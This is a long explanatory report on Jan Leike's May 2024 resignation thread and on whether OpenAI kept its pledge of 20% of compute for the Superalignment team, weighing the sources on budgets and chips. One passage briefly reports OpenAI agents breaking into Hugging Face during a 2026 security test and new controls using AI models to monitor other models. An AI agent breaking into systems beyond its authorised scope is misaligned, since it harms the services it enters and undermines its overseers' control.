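# Jan Leike's May 2024 claim that OpenAI put products before safety culture

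## The resignation thread and its three charges

On 17 May 2024, three days after announcing his resignation from OpenAI, the machine-learning researcher Jan Leike explained his decision in a series of posts on X. He had led research on keeping future AI systems under human control at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and that he doubted the company was on course to be ready for the far more capable systems it was trying to build. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur whose reaction appears in the blog post *OpenAI Exodus*, knew of no earlier case of an OpenAI executive saying publicly that the company put capabilities ahead of safety research.

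### Leike, OpenAI and the Superalignment team

Leike earned a doctorate in machine learning at the Australian National University, spent six months at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and then worked on AI safety at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. He moved to OpenAI in early 2021. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's superalignment team dead in the water after two key departures* quotes a post from that time in which he praised the company's use of human preferences to align GPT-3, an early large language model. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, Leike still described himself on his blog as "optimistic about our alignment approach". Before his May 2024 complaint, then, Leike had believed in the company's way of working and had helped to shape it.

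OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most mental work, benefits everyone. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the company's president, has recalled that the founders soon saw they would need far more capital than they could raise as a charity, because they wanted to build supercomputers of unprecedented size. They added a for-profit arm under the nonprofit board's control. Much of the money goes on compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips called GPUs) used to train, study and run AI models. The same chips can be used to serve customers, train the next model or run a safety experiment, so teams inside an AI company compete for them.

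OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, signed the announcement and were to lead the team together. It would work on superintelligence, which they described as a much higher level of capability than AGI. Developers then aligned models mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. That works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Leike and Sutskever argued that nobody would be able to do so reliably with systems much smarter than humans, so existing methods would fail.

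Their plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as capable as a human researcher, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. This required a training method that used AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, automated searches for bad behaviour and for its causes inside the model, and a final stress test in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its techniques detected them. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the effort. Because the method itself depended on compute, a team with too few chips could not make up the shortage by working more slowly on paper.

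The team was small. *OpenAI Exodus* estimates that it had about 20 people, based on an interview Leike gave in late 2023. It was also only one part of OpenAI's safety work. The founding announcement described the team's work as an addition to existing efforts on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and in October 2023 the company launched a separate preparedness team to study catastrophic risks.

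### The November 2023 crisis

On 17 November 2023, six months before Leike left, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever was one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal and was the one who told Altman, according to Manila Bulletin's *A former OpenAI leader says safety has 'taken a backseat to shiny products'* (2024). Brockman quit in protest, investors revolted, and nearly all of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too and expressed regret. Altman was back in charge within five days. Sutskever remained an employee but stopped working from the San Francisco office, according to a Bloomberg story that Daily Maverick ran as *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024). Leike's name was not on the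 staff letter, Fast Company Middle East noted, though that does not show he sided with the board.

### The dates, 14 to 17 May 2024

On Monday 13 May OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation in a lifelike voice. The next day Sutskever announced that he was leaving and said he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under its current leaders. Hours later Leike posted only "I resigned". The New York Times had already reported his exit by then, judging by comments under *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong.

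Published accounts differ on the day of that post. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues as another of Sam Altman’s chiefs follows Ilya*, put it on Tuesday, and Business Insider's *Sam Altman gracefully thanked his OpenAI cofounder who quit* (2024) put it on Tuesday night. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates it to Wednesday, 15 May, and Daily Dot to "Wednesday night".

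Time zones explain most of the disagreement over the date. Every post on X has an identification number that encodes when it was posted, and the number on Leike's post decodes to 9:43 p.m. on Tuesday 14 May in San Francisco, which was 12:43 a.m. on Wednesday in New York. Either date can therefore be correct, but "Wednesday night" is wrong in every American time zone. This report uses San Francisco time because OpenAI is based there.

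Leike wrote that his last day at work, as distinct from the day he announced his resignation, was Thursday 16 May, and Manila Bulletin confirms this. He posted the thread on Friday 17 May, just before 9 a.m. in San Francisco, as determined by the same method.

Later that Friday, OpenAI confirmed that the Superalignment team no longer existed as a separate unit. The company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, and named John Schulman, another co-founder, as scientific lead for alignment. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said the change began "weeks ago". If so, the reorganisation began before either leader announced an exit, and their departures cannot fully explain it.

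The team had already been shrinking. OpenAI had dismissed two of its researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, after moving Izmailov to other work, and William Saunders had resigned in February. Counting the two leaders, at least five people had left a group of about 20 within roughly six months. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Sutskever's exit was the last straw for Leike after a series of disagreements with the company. This is a single anonymous account, but it fits what Leike then wrote.

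### The thread, post by post

Leike opened by saying he was leaving his jobs as head of alignment, Superalignment lead and executive. He said his team had released InstructGPT, the first large language model trained with RLHF, and had published early work on scalable oversight (using AI to help people check AI) and weak-to-strong generalisation (whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model). He thanked colleagues inside and outside the team and called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done.

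Leike then explained why he was leaving. He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but he had long disagreed with "OpenAI leadership" about the company's "core priorities", and they had reached "a breaking point". By his account, the dispute was about priorities in general and predated both the GPT-4o launch and Sutskever's exit.

The next posts set out what he thought the priorities should have been. Much more of the company's "bandwidth", its attention and capacity, should go on preparing for the next generations of models. He named eight areas:

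- security
- monitoring
- preparedness
- safety
- adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave
- alignment, including superalignment
- confidentiality
- societal impact

Only one of the eight topics Leike listed was his own team's subject. He said these problems are hard to get right and added, "I am concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there."

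Leike then wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over "the past few months". Sometimes its members "were struggling for compute", he said, and the research was getting harder and harder to do.

The most quoted post came next. Leike called building machines smarter than people inherently dangerous and said OpenAI carried a responsibility on behalf of all humanity. But over "the past years", he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. Processes are formal safety procedures, such as the checks a model must pass before release.

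Leike closed by saying that OpenAI was long overdue in taking the implications of AGI seriously and had to become "a safety-first AGI company". He urged its employees to "feel the AGI", an in-house slogan for taking the prospect seriously, and to act with the gravity their work called for. He told them he believed they could "ship" the necessary change in culture, using the software industry's word for releasing a product. The last post was the easiest for people at OpenAI to accept. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee well known on X, quoted it with approval but declined to endorse the rest.

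Some early reports got Leike's wording slightly wrong. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, have him asking staff to act in a way that suits what they are "doing", but he wrote "building". The quotations here follow the full text reproduced in *OpenAI Exodus*.

### Three claims that evidence can test

Much of the thread is exhortation, which no evidence could confirm or refute. Three claims are left once that is set aside:

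1. The Superalignment team was short of compute because of decisions by OpenAI's leadership.
2. Safety culture and processes had lost priority to products "over the past years".
3. OpenAI was not on course to be ready for its next generations of models.

In the first claim, Leike said his team was "sometimes" short of compute. He implied, but did not write, that leadership caused the shortage. Readers inferred this from the surrounding posts about a long disagreement over priorities. The inference is fair, but it needs its own evidence. Records of what the team asked for, what it received and who decided would help a lot, as would a comparison with other teams. If OpenAI was turning down every research group at about the same rate because it had too few chips, the shortage would be real but the complaint against leadership would be much weaker.

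The second claim covers a much longer period. The Superalignment team was ten months old and its troubles with compute went back a few months, whereas "the past years" takes in most of Leike's time at the company. Leike is also making a comparison, that safety had more weight before, or at least that products gained at its expense. One hurried launch would not establish that. A series of them might, as might evidence that managers skipped or shortened written review procedures when a release date was near. Launches that OpenAI held back on safety grounds would count against the claim, and Brockman maintained in an 18 May reply, also signed by Altman, that the company was willing to delay releases for that reason, according to Axios.

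The third charge is a forecast, which Leike put as a worry. Nobody could check it until later models arrived and outsiders could see what OpenAI had in place for them in the eight areas on the list. Altman's first reply, on the day of the thread, bears mostly on this charge. He agreed that the company had "a lot more to do" and promised that it would do it, but he did not concede that the company was heading the wrong way.

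Some of the claims could be true even if others were false. OpenAI could have given one research team too few chips and still reviewed its products carefully, or given the team everything it asked for and still been unprepared for what came next.

### What Leike left out

Leike gave no figure for the compute his team had requested or received, so "struggling" could describe a team with a tenth of what it needed or one with nine-tenths. He also did not mention the 20% pledge, but some readers made the link. *OpenAI Exodus* describes the thread as asserting that OpenAI had dishonoured its public commitment, which is more than Leike wrote, because a team can be short of compute without a promise having been broken. The claim of a broken promise came from other people, including the half-dozen anonymous sources who told Fortune (2024) that the team never got the promised share.

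Leike named no executive either. "OpenAI leadership" could mean Altman, Brockman, the chief technology officer Mira Murati, the research managers who allocated chips, or all of them. Sutskever was part of the leadership as chief scientist, but he also co-led the team that was short of chips. Testing the first claim requires finding out who made the decisions, which can't be learned from the thread.

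Leike also did not name a launch. GPT-4o had come out four days earlier, and many readers took it to be one of the "shiny products", but that was a guess. If he had named a launch, outsiders could have compared its safety testing with the company's own rules and with earlier releases. Instead, they have to choose the launches themselves and may pick the ones that suit their case. He may have been vague partly for legal reasons, because OpenAI was then asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

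Leike was concerned about the next generations of models and about systems much smarter than people. He did not write that any model OpenAI had released was dangerous, so OpenAI cannot answer him by pointing to ChatGPT's record up to May 2024, however good it was. Likewise, harm from a product already on sale would not by itself show that the company was unprepared for what it planned to build, though it would bear on his second claim if weak review had let the product through.

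## What the promise of 20% of compute meant

The 20% pledge is the only public standard for judging Leike's complaint about compute. Whether OpenAI kept it depends on how one reads two sentences in the Superalignment announcement of 5 July 2023. In the summary at the top, Leike and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they repeated the promise and added a period, "over the next four years", and a purpose, "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". They did not give a schedule or an amount in chips or dollars.

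### A fifth of what

The phrase "secured to date" makes the pledge a fixed amount, as Leike confirmed within weeks. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, the podcaster Daniel Filan (2023) asked whether OpenAI would keep to roughly the same proportion as it acquired more chips. Leike answered that it depended on how things went. He said "secured" meant everything OpenAI could use at that moment plus everything it had ordered. The work might need much less than a fifth of that, he said, or a lot more, in which case "we have to go back and ask for more".

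He also explained why OpenAI chose that number. It had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but if it were much larger, people could doubt that OpenAI would hand over the compute while still training frontier models. Leike thought it plausible that the pledge exceeded all other investment in alignment combined.

In a document for the British government's AI Safety Summit in October 2023, OpenAI (2023) set a cut-off date for the compute it was counting, promising a fifth of what it "had secured by June 2023". But the wording was a little weaker than in July, as OpenAI now "plan[ned] to dedicate" the compute rather than "dedicating" it.

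Many people thought OpenAI had promised more than this. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike two weeks after the announcement for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, told listeners that OpenAI would give "over 20% of their computational resources" to the project. Wiblin passed on a sceptical listener's objection that OpenAI's compute was growing every year, so a fifth of its current compute might end up small compared with a fifth of its future compute. Leike did not dispute this. He said that the purchase orders made the amount very large, and that people should compare it with earlier spending on alignment, not with spending on capabilities. He said it exceeded the earlier alignment spending by a lot more than three times.

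OpenAI was partly to blame for the confusion. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, quotes OpenAI's safety standards page as saying the company is "committing 20% of our compute" to superintelligence alignment. The passage leaves out the words "secured to date", so anyone who read only that page would expect a fifth of all the company's compute.

### Over what schedule

Compute can mean a stock of machines or an amount of machine time. A fifth of the compute secured by mid-2023 could therefore mean a fifth of the machines, reserved for four years, or a fifth of what all the machines do in one year, spread over four years. The second amount is a quarter of the first.

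A source familiar with the research team's work said there was never a clear metric for calculating the 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). According to the source, nobody told the team whether the promise meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or a variable amount that might be "1% or 2% for the first three years" with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

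A late peak would have made some sense. Leike told Wiblin that none of the team's methods was yet ready to run at scale, and told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to use the compute wisely. The largest use he foresaw was running the automated alignment researcher, which did not exist. But Leike also told Filan that the commitment assured the team that "there will be compute to do this", so that a strategy of turning compute into alignment could succeed. A promise without a schedule is a poor assurance, because researchers who don't know whether they will get 1% or 20% of the machines next year cannot plan a large experiment.

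### A worked example

Suppose that OpenAI's whole fleet does 100 units of computing in the first year of the pledge, that this amount triples each year, and, for now, that "secured" covers only the first-year fleet. The table shows how many units each reading gives to alignment, with the share of that year's fleet in brackets.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
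|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole fleet, for comparison* | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| A fifth of the first-year fleet, reserved for four years | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 (2%) |
| A fifth of the first year's computing, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| A fifth of the first year's computing, mostly in year 4 | 2 (2%) | 2 (0.7%) | 2 (0.2%) | 14 (0.5%) | 20 (0.5%) |
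| A fifth of the whole fleet every year | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 (20%) |

The largest total is forty times the smallest. The back-loaded row is the oddest because the "bulk" that arrives in the fourth year is only 0.5% of the compute OpenAI would be running by then, so a company growing this fast can keep a fixed promise with little sacrifice by waiting.

If OpenAI had already ordered all the machines for the second year, it had "secured" 300 units, and a fifth of that is 60. It could hardly have handed over all 60 at once, because that would have been 60% of the machines then running. Those 60 units would be 20% of the fleet in the second year, 6.7% in the third and 2.2% in the fourth. So on Leike's definition, the pledge probably included some delay.

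OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), put it at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, measured by the electrical power the data centres can draw. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 40 megawatts. If OpenAI had reserved that much for alignment every year, the share would have been 20% in 2023, 6.7% in 2024 and about 2.1% in 2025. If it had spread one year's worth over four years, alignment would have had 10 megawatts, or 5%, 1.7% and about 0.5% of the total in those three years. A fifth of each year's total would have been 40, 120 and about 380 megawatts.

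These numbers are rough. Friar gives one figure per year, so the base in June 2023 may have been lower than 0.2 gigawatts. Counting outstanding orders would raise it, perhaps by a lot. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so 40 megawatts of 2023 machines would be less than 2.1% of OpenAI's actual computing capacity in 2025.

Friar's figures also suggest what the promise could cost. She wrote that revenue had grown in step with compute, from $2 billion a year in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and called compute "the scarcest resource in AI". On the crude assumption that every megawatt earned the same, 40 megawatts in 2023 corresponded to about $400 million of revenue a year. The people who allocated chips therefore had a strong reason to want the pledge kept small or fulfilled late.

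### What OpenAI could already have broken by May 2024

Leike posted the thread ten months into the four-year period. If OpenAI had promised to reserve a fifth of its mid-2023 compute for the team from the start, and Kahn's sources are right that the team never received close to that amount, OpenAI had already broken its promise. The present tense in the announcement ("dedicating") fits a promise that applied from the start, although a gradual start would be reasonable given the purchase orders.

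If the promise meant a fifth of all OpenAI's compute as it grew, OpenAI would also have broken it, and by a wider margin. But the wording supports this reading least, and Leike declined to endorse it when Filan suggested it in July 2023.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept the promise if the compute was to be spread evenly. The first year ran until July 2024, so by mid-May the team should have had a little over 4 of the 5 units due. Kahn's sources compared what the team got with 20%, but a team getting the 5% due under an even spread would also be far below 20%. The 1–2% share that later emerged would be less than 5 units in a fleet of 100, but 2% of a fleet that had already grown to 250 is exactly 5. Deciding this would require the actual budgets.

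OpenAI could not have broken a back-loaded promise on quantity in the first year, and strictly it still has not, because the four years end in July 2027. But this holds only if the compute was meant for more than the Superalignment team. If it was meant for that team alone, OpenAI made the promise impossible to keep when it dissolved the team in May 2024, because no team would remain to receive the bulk of the compute in the fourth year.

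### What OpenAI told the senators

In a letter to Altman on 22 July, five members of the US Senate (2024), including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked twelve questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the real percentage was.

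The senators cited both the Superalignment announcement and Kahn's article in a footnote, but they paraphrased the promise loosely. They left out "secured to date", which made the promise much larger, but they also broadened its purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general, which made it much easier to meet.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. Like the senators, he described the commitment as covering safety work broadly, saying it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and not just to one team. But he returned to the narrower base, saying OpenAI had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured". He gave the timeframe as "a multi-year period" instead of the original four years, and said OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment.

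Altman made the same case on X the next day. As quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, he wrote that OpenAI had promised in July 2023 to give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company. NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* summarizes Kwon's letter as promising 20% of "its computing resources". Both versions leave out the word "secured". So the public again heard that the promise covered 20% of all OpenAI's compute, although Kwon's letter committed the company to 20% of what it had a year earlier.

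### One team, one problem or all safety work

Critics objected that OpenAI was rewriting its promise after the fact, and they had a fair amount of evidence. Leike and Sutskever had announced the team and the compute in one sentence, under the title *Introducing Superalignment*, and "this effort" most naturally means the work that team was being set up to do. In its October 2023 summit document, OpenAI put the pledge in its passage on the Superalignment team, right after naming the team's leaders and goal. Journalists understood it the same way. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) reported that the team itself would get access to the 20%.

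The longer version of the pledge supports the critics' case less. In it, OpenAI dedicates the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, then calls the new team its "chief basic research bet" and adds that "we expect many teams to contribute". In July 2023, when Wiblin suggested that the team might have about the most compute per person anywhere, Leike said that this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". For instance, his group might develop a method, and a team that was better at scaling methods up might then use most of the compute on it.

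That remark is OpenAI's best evidence. Leike made it about two weeks after the launch, before any public dispute, and as co-leader he had good reason to claim the compute for his team if he thought it was theirs. So Kwon was right that OpenAI had not reserved the 20% for a single team.

Kwon's other claim, that the pledge covered safety work across the company, doesn't fit the announcement well. Leike and Sutskever had distinguished the team's work in that announcement from existing efforts on current models, misuse, bias and other risks. Leike made the same distinction in both interviews. He told Wiblin that fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and monitoring for abuse would continue as part of the ChatGPT product. He told Filan that probably more than a hundred people across many other teams were by then working on aligning current models.

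If all of that counts, OpenAI may have been using a large part of the 20% before it promised anything, and it could have kept the pledge by relabelling existing work, without adding any chips. This is hard to reconcile with Leike's description of a more than threefold increase in alignment spending.

OpenAI could reply that the line between the promised research and safety work on current models is blurred, and to some extent it is. Leike wanted to find out whether his team's techniques would help align GPT-5, and under the announcement, other teams would take new methods "up to deployment". On any fair reading, then, some safety work on current models would count, though testing a chatbot for bias would not. Kwon's word "always" refers to what executives intended in July 2023, which only internal documents from that time could confirm.

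The most defensible reading is that OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, whichever team did the work. This is only a limited defense of OpenAI. If the company's main research bet was not getting the compute, then either other teams were working on superintelligence alignment at a large scale during those ten months or OpenAI was saving most of the compute for later. Kwon and Altman named no such team and gave no schedule when they defended the pledge.

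### Whether OpenAI has published a figure

OpenAI appears not to have published any figure for the compute it spends on safety, either as an amount or as a share of its total. In their letter, the senators asked for a percentage only if the company did not plan to honour the pledge, so Kwon could say that OpenAI was honouring it without giving a number.

The closest thing to a figure came in August 2026, a month after OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI said its new security controls, which include more use of AI models to monitor other models in training and testing, would add an average of 20% to the compute needed for "aspects of training". The match with the 2023 number is a coincidence, since this 20% is an overhead on some training work. Converting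 it to a share of OpenAI's total compute would require knowing how much compute that work uses. The monitoring would count towards the pledge as Kwon described it in 2024, but under the July 2023 wording it would count only to the extent that it helps to align superintelligence.

Outside experts also told Fortune that OpenAI's investigation of the break-in probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute, but that estimate covers only one incident. To check the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by June 2023 (including orders), how much of it had since gone to alignment, and which projects the company counted toward it.

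## How the team's requests for compute were decided

The Superalignment team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary budget process, and the company's public 20% pledge seems to have had little influence on those decisions. Almost everything known about that process comes from people on or near the team who talked to journalists, most of them anonymously.

### The quarterly budget and flex requests

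The half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn for Fortune said OpenAI reassessed its regular compute budget every quarter. They said that between budget meetings, researchers with a new project could ask for flex compute, meaning GPUs beyond what the budget had given them.

OpenAI routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests, the sources said. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team when a request was refused. Of the others involved in the decisions, Kahn names only Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Kahn does not report whether Altman was involved, though as chief executive he could presumably have overruled a refusal.

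These names help identify the "OpenAI leadership" that Leike complained about, but only for flex requests. It is still unknown who set the quarterly budget, which mattered more because the team could count on that compute when planning its work. If a flex request was refused, the team could shrink the experiment or wait up to three months and argue for a bigger budget.

A four-year promise is hard to keep under this system. OpenAI would have needed to set chips aside before the quarterly bargaining began, but the team had to make its case again every quarter. Counting by calendar quarters, the team existed for only four budgets, from the summer of 2023 to the spring of 2024. Those budgets and a log of flex requests would settle most of the dispute, but OpenAI has not released them.

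### The accounts from May and June 2024

TechCrunch published the first account, from one person on the team, on 18 May 2024. Kahn's article followed three days later. Its six or so sources agreed that the team never came close to getting the promised share, but disagreed about when the shortage began. Five supported Leike's account and said that access to compute got worse after the November 2023 crisis. One said the team had been short of compute from the start.

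These two versions are partly compatible, since access that "worsened" in November may already have been poor. They differ on how much the crisis affected access. A shortage that existed in the summer of 2023 cannot have begun with Sutskever's loss of influence, though that loss could have made it worse. Leike's phrase "the past few months" fits the majority version better.

Quartz repeated these findings the same week but took them from Fortune, so its article adds no evidence about the team. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment, and had not responded to Fortune either.

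In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, spoke under his own name. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there had been "some reprioritization" after the November crisis and "a decision to not keep that commitment". This goes further than anything in Kahn's article, because managers could break a promise by turning down one request after another without ever deciding to break it. Aschenbrenner did not tell Patel who made the decision or when.

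Aschenbrenner also thought the pledge was meant to protect long-term safety research by fixing a commitment to it. OpenAI had recognised in advance, he said, that something else, such as a new product, would always seem more urgent. He thought people could reasonably disagree about how much compute the team should have had. He objected that OpenAI had made the promise publicly, used it to recruit people, and then put more urgent things first anyway.

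### The 1–2% figure and the old chips

None of these accounts gave a figure for what the team actually received. One appeared in April 2026, when the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes its passage on compute. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told the magazine that its actual resources were between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". (A cluster is a large group of chips wired together so that they can share a job.)

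The newsletter Tech Brew also reports both findings but combines them, as 1–2% "on the oldest hardware". The evidence for the percentage is stronger, because four people gave it, while one person described the hardware and was referring to most of the team's compute, not all of it.

The figure matches a reading of the pledge that one of Kahn's sources had mentioned two years earlier, in which the team would get 1% or 2% in the first three years and most of its compute after that. This may be a coincidence, or the source may have picked those numbers because they were close to what the team was getting.

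The New Yorker wrote that the promised 20% was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. On that scale, 1% would be worth about $50 million and 2% about $100 million. Either would be a lot of compute for a team that, by Kahn's count, had about 25 members left when OpenAI dissolved it. But the team's plan depended on a very large amount of compute, so a budget that was generous by academic standards could still have been too small.

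The percentage also depends on which total is used. "The company's compute" presumably includes the chips used to run ChatGPT and to train the next big model. If those two uses took four-fifths of the total, a team with 1–2% of the company's compute would have had 5–10% of what was left for all other research, which sounds much less like neglect. OpenAI has not published the split.

It is also unclear which months the four people had in mind. OpenAI's total compute was roughly tripling each year, so a team that kept the same chips could have seen its share of compute fall from 2% in July 2023 to about 0.8% by May 2024. Its members would have seen other groups' experiments grow while theirs could not.

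Older chips would make the shortage worse than it appears from the percentage alone. They do fewer calculations per second and usually have less memory, so researchers need more of them to run a large model. If the team had 2% of OpenAI's chips and those chips ran at half the company's average speed, it had 1% of the computing power. It is unclear whether the four people allowed for this in their estimate.

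According to the New Yorker, the researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but the passage that Mowshowitz quotes includes no denial of the 1–2% figure or of the claim about the oldest cluster. If the researchers did get worse hardware, the reason may not have been revenue. OpenAI might, for example, have kept its best cluster for training new models, which earn nothing until the company releases them.

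### What Murati reportedly told Leike

The New Yorker also reported that when Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The magazine does not name its source for this exchange in the passage Mowshowitz excerpted. Leike is the most likely source, since he spoke to the magazine on the record and said of the superalignment effort that "it was a pretty effective retention tool".

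If Murati did tell him this, it is the strongest evidence against OpenAI on compute, because she helped to decide the requests. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's July 2024 letter to the senators, in which the company maintained that it was still honouring the pledge, since an executive who thought the compute was coming later would have told Leike to wait.

A more charitable reading is that Leike was asking for a fifth of the compute for his own team immediately, and Murati meant that this was never realistic. She could still have expected OpenAI to provide a smaller amount, or the full amount later. Her exact words would help to decide between the readings, but the magazine paraphrased them.

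Neither Murati nor McGrew responded to Kahn in 2024, and neither appears to have described these decisions publicly since. Both announced on the same day in September 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). In May 2026 a court heard Murati's recorded testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

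That remark was about how Altman dealt with people in general, and it doesn't show what happened to the team's chips. But it suggests how a company could announce a commitment that its chief technology officer considered impossible. According to the New Yorker, Altman argued in the spring of 2023 for setting up an in-house superalignment team. If he and Murati had different ideas of what OpenAI was promising, Leike could have received sincere assurances from one and refusals from the other.

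### How many people are behind the reports

The sources add up to about 14 people: Leike, Aschenbrenner, one source for TechCrunch, six for Fortune, four for the New Yorker, and the researcher who described the old cluster to the New Yorker. The real number is probably lower, because the same people may have spoken to more than one outlet, and that researcher may be one of the New Yorker's four.

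At least about eight people have probably said that the team was short of compute: Fortune's six sources, Aschenbrenner and Leike. Aschenbrenner is probably not one of the six, who were afraid of losing their jobs, their vested equity (shares they had already earned), or both. OpenAI had already dismissed him, and he told Patel that he had turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because he did not want to sign the agreement that came with it. Leike is also unlikely to be one of the six, since five of them were confirming his account.

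The eight colleagues are not independent witnesses, though. McGrew delivered the refusals, perhaps only to the team's leaders, and other members may have heard about them from Leike. What each person could know also depends on the claim. Any researcher can find out which cluster an experiment is running on, so a single team member is a good source for the claim about old chips. Estimating the team's share of OpenAI's compute requires knowing the company's total, which a junior researcher might not know. The New Yorker's four sources may have included people who knew it, but their positions are not public.

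The sources had reasons to be bitter. OpenAI had just dissolved their team when Fortune spoke to them, and it had dismissed Aschenbrenner, partly, he believed, for taking his security concerns to the board. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, within weeks of leaving. But speaking was also risky, because OpenAI's exit agreements then allowed it to take back the vested equity of former staff who criticised it, and Fortune's sources believed it might. Given that risk, they are unlikely to have said things they knew were false, though they may well have given a one-sided account of something true.

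All the accounts also come from the team's side of the dispute. Nobody who managed OpenAI's clusters, set its budgets, or worked on a research team competing for the same chips has given a public account. The accounts are therefore good evidence of what the Superalignment team experienced, but much weaker evidence of why its requests were decided as they were.

### Low priority or a general shortage

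OpenAI was short of compute before it made the pledge. GeekWire, a technology news site, found text messages from Altman to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in documents from Musk's lawsuit. In mid-January 2023, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "just so out of capacity" and was giving users a bad experience. About two weeks later, he wrote that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

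The shortage of compute continued. In February 2024, during the months Leike complained about, the Wall Street Journal described Altman's plan for a chip venture costing $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Later, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, Brockman complained in a video that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research in general. If that demand was limiting every kind of research, the Superalignment team may have been treated no worse than a team working on better reasoning, for example.

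The team probably also had many competitors for compute. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) is an interview with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, who helps decide which ideas get compute. By then, the job involved ranking about 300 projects in a research lab of 500 people. OpenAI was smaller in early 2024 and had different people in charge, but any ranking like this will disappoint most of those who ask for compute.

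A refused request is therefore weak evidence of low priority. To tell whether leadership put the team near the back of the queue, an outsider would have to compare it with other research teams:

| Record | What it would show if the team had low priority | What it would show if every team was short |
|---|---|---|
| Flex requests | Executives approved fewer of this team's requests than of similar ones from other teams | Approval rates were about the same |
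| Quarterly budgets | The team's share of research compute was low for its size, or fell after November 2023 | Its share was in line with other teams' and held steady |
| Hardware | Other research teams ran on newer chips | Most small research teams used the old cluster |
| Reasons for refusals | Spare chips existed and went to other projects | No spare chips existed |

Even these records would need careful interpretation. A team that asks for five times its budget will be refused more often than one that asks for a tenth more, so the size of the requests matters as much as their number. A team with a new method to test may also deserve more compute than one that is still working out how to use what it has. Leike had told Filan that his own team was still working this out.

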